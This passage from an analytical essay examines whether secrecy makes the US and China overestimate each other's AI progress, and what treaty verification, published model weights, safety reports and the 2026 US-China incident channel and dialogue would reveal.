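Supporters' reply is therefore strongest for modest agreements. Daley himself takes seriously a treaty under which each state would declare its largest training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them, without limiting what it develops. Inspectors could check such a treaty mainly by examining chips and records of their use, but they would need to learn much more to verify a ban on research. For now, states seem to give up little by revealing the location and number of chips in known data centres. They might also give up fairly little by revealing what those chips are doing, if the monitoring devices work,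 but they would give up a lot by opening their research to inspection.

### Do AI rivals overestimate each other?

The strong form of the argument requires that secrecy about AI make rivals overestimate one another and speed up in response. There is good evidence that fear of falling behind affects policy. In a May 2025 interview quoted by Cankaya and colleagues, Vice President Vance said of a pause in dangerous AI development, "The honest answer to that is that I don't know." He worried that China might continue while the United States stopped.

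Baker and colleagues report that technology lobbyists in Washington argued that strict safety rules would give America's advantage to China. They also say the Chinese government retreated from stricter safety proposals while people in China argued that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. In each country, concern about falling behind seems to have weakened the case for regulation.

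This does not show that either government overestimated the other. Vance did not say how good China's models were. He was unsure what China would do, and publishing its models would not have resolved that uncertainty. An agreement with reliable checks might, but that gain belongs in T. President Trump's explanation fits the strong form even less well. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that when reporters asked him in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. Learning that its rival is weaker than it thought would not reassure a government that resists slowing down because it believes it is ahead.

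The Chinese experts in Chen's article in the state-run *Global Times* think American anxiety about China is distorting US policy. Their view is the nearest equivalent to Rubanov's complaint in 1988 that opponents of disarmament were exploiting ignorance of Soviet forces. But the experts attribute the anxiety to China's rapid development of AI, much of which is public, not to Chinese secrecy.

The clearest recent mistake was an underestimate. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned almost as well as the best American models. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Investors had apparently not expected a Chinese company to do so well with so little compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations,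 which 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could complete in under five days.

Secrecy was not the main reason for the surprise. In December 2024, before the market fell, DeepSeek publicly released the model it built R1 on, along with a technical report on how it trained that model and what the final run cost. Share prices are also a poor measure of what American intelligence agencies believed, since investors were mainly asking how many Nvidia chips the world would need.

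R1 still shows that openness can make a rival look stronger. The release worked very well if the Chinese government wanted recognition for Chinese technology, but G would have been negative if the aim had been to calm the Americans. Khrushchev also wanted to look strong, but he had to hide his missiles because he had so few, whereas DeepSeek could let everyone test its model.

The bomber gap is good evidence for the second premise because American analysts later counted the Soviet bombers and found that they had overestimated the number. Nobody outside the laboratories can yet make a similar check on unreleased AI models. American officials may be overestimating secret Chinese systems, or the reverse, but the public evidence does not show it.

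### What published weights and safety reports reveal

A company that publishes a model's weights reveals more about the model than any inspector could learn from a short visit. Outsiders can test the model for as long as they like, and they can also keep and adapt it. A comparable Soviet disclosure would have been giving the Americans a working SS-20 missile and letting them copy it.

Even so, releasing an AI system would not reassure a rival that a government had no better one in secret, since a government hiding a better one could release the same system. To convince the rival, the government would have to account for its large computers or let someone inspect its research.

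Safety reports reveal less about the model. A company can describe the tests it ran, the dangerous abilities it found and the precautions it took without releasing the weights, though readers usually have to trust its account. Such a report might show a rival roughly what is possible without revealing the method. Similarly, the December statement on cryptography disclosed that AI systems had found important weaknesses but left out the details. That disclosure may encourage others to look for the weaknesses.

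Companies also have commercial reasons to make their models look good. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published the best scorer. If the 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the winner's score would be about two standard deviations too high on average. Another study they cite found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been exposed to test questions in training.

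By the economists' reasoning, a company that wants to look strong but stays silent suggests that it has little to show. Selective disclosure may therefore cause more overestimation than secrecy does. Tests like Trask and colleagues' could correct those overestimates by letting outsiders confirm a score without getting the model's weights. They would not help with a company that is hiding a strong model for security reasons, because its silence looks much the same as a weak company's.

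### The leader and the state behind

A state that is behind usually has less to lose from inspection. The leading state probably knows better methods already, so V is lower, and the weaker state's own inspectors may learn something useful in return. Grinevsky argued for the Stockholm inspections in 1986 partly because Soviet inspectors would learn about NATO. The leading state has more to lose from mutual inspection for the same reasons. Checks that reveal little would reduce both the weaker state's gain and the leading state's loss.

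Daley expects a state that is behind to welcome monitoring that gives it early warning. A leading state that expects its advantage to be lasting and decisive has little reason to agree. Monitoring appeals to both only if neither thinks a small lead will become permanent. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed halt would give up the American lead, but they estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If they are right, the United States would be giving up a valuable but short-lived advantage.

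A state that is behind may also have a reason for secrecy, because showing its weakness may encourage the leading state to press its advantage, as Khrushchev feared in 1955. This danger is greater for a secret weapons programme than for a commercial chatbot, whose performance anyone can measure. A leading state that could clearly see its rival's weakness might instead relax and spend more time on safety, but nothing in Trump's statement suggests that he would.

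A treaty could offer the weaker state a more definite benefit: access to advanced chips. The United States restricts exports of these chips because it cannot be sure how buyers will use them. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on use could replace some of these bans, which would give China more chips and American companies more sales. Both countries would gain a lot, even if neither had overestimated the other. The weak form of the satellite argument needs a separate motive for openness, and access to chips is a plausible one.

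### What Washington and Beijing have said

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip export controls were not discussed, so the talks did not offer China looser controls in return for openness.

President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to use the term, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it artificial intelligence. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments also agreed to speed up work on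 military crisis communications.

Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define "incident". The channel would let the two governments tell each other about an accident or attack, but the published descriptions include no way to check those reports. Each government would give up little through this form of openness, because it would decide what to disclose and when.

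On the American side, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He was clearly opposing an international authority over AI. It is less clear that he would object to the United States and China agreeing to inspect each other, since that would not require such an authority.

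The American government has been more willing to discuss outside review at home. On 29 September Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a document on AI. It covers "internal and external review" of the technology, according to American press accounts repeated in a Xinhua report, *白宫与美AI巨头签协议 涉及内外部审查* (王 and 胡, 2026). Review by an American body would expose a company's secrets to people its own government can prosecute, which is a much smaller risk than admitting Chinese inspectors.

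None of these statements accepts or rejects mutual inspection of data centres. The Chinese government's agreement to a dialogue shows that it is willing to discuss risks, and the experts in the *Global Times* were not speaking for it. That November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a study of possible checks. They concluded that arrangements acceptable to both countries would need more research, testing and discussions with the authorities.

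Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen, where they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an officer who studies a computer's recommendation and one who approves it without reading it may press the same button.
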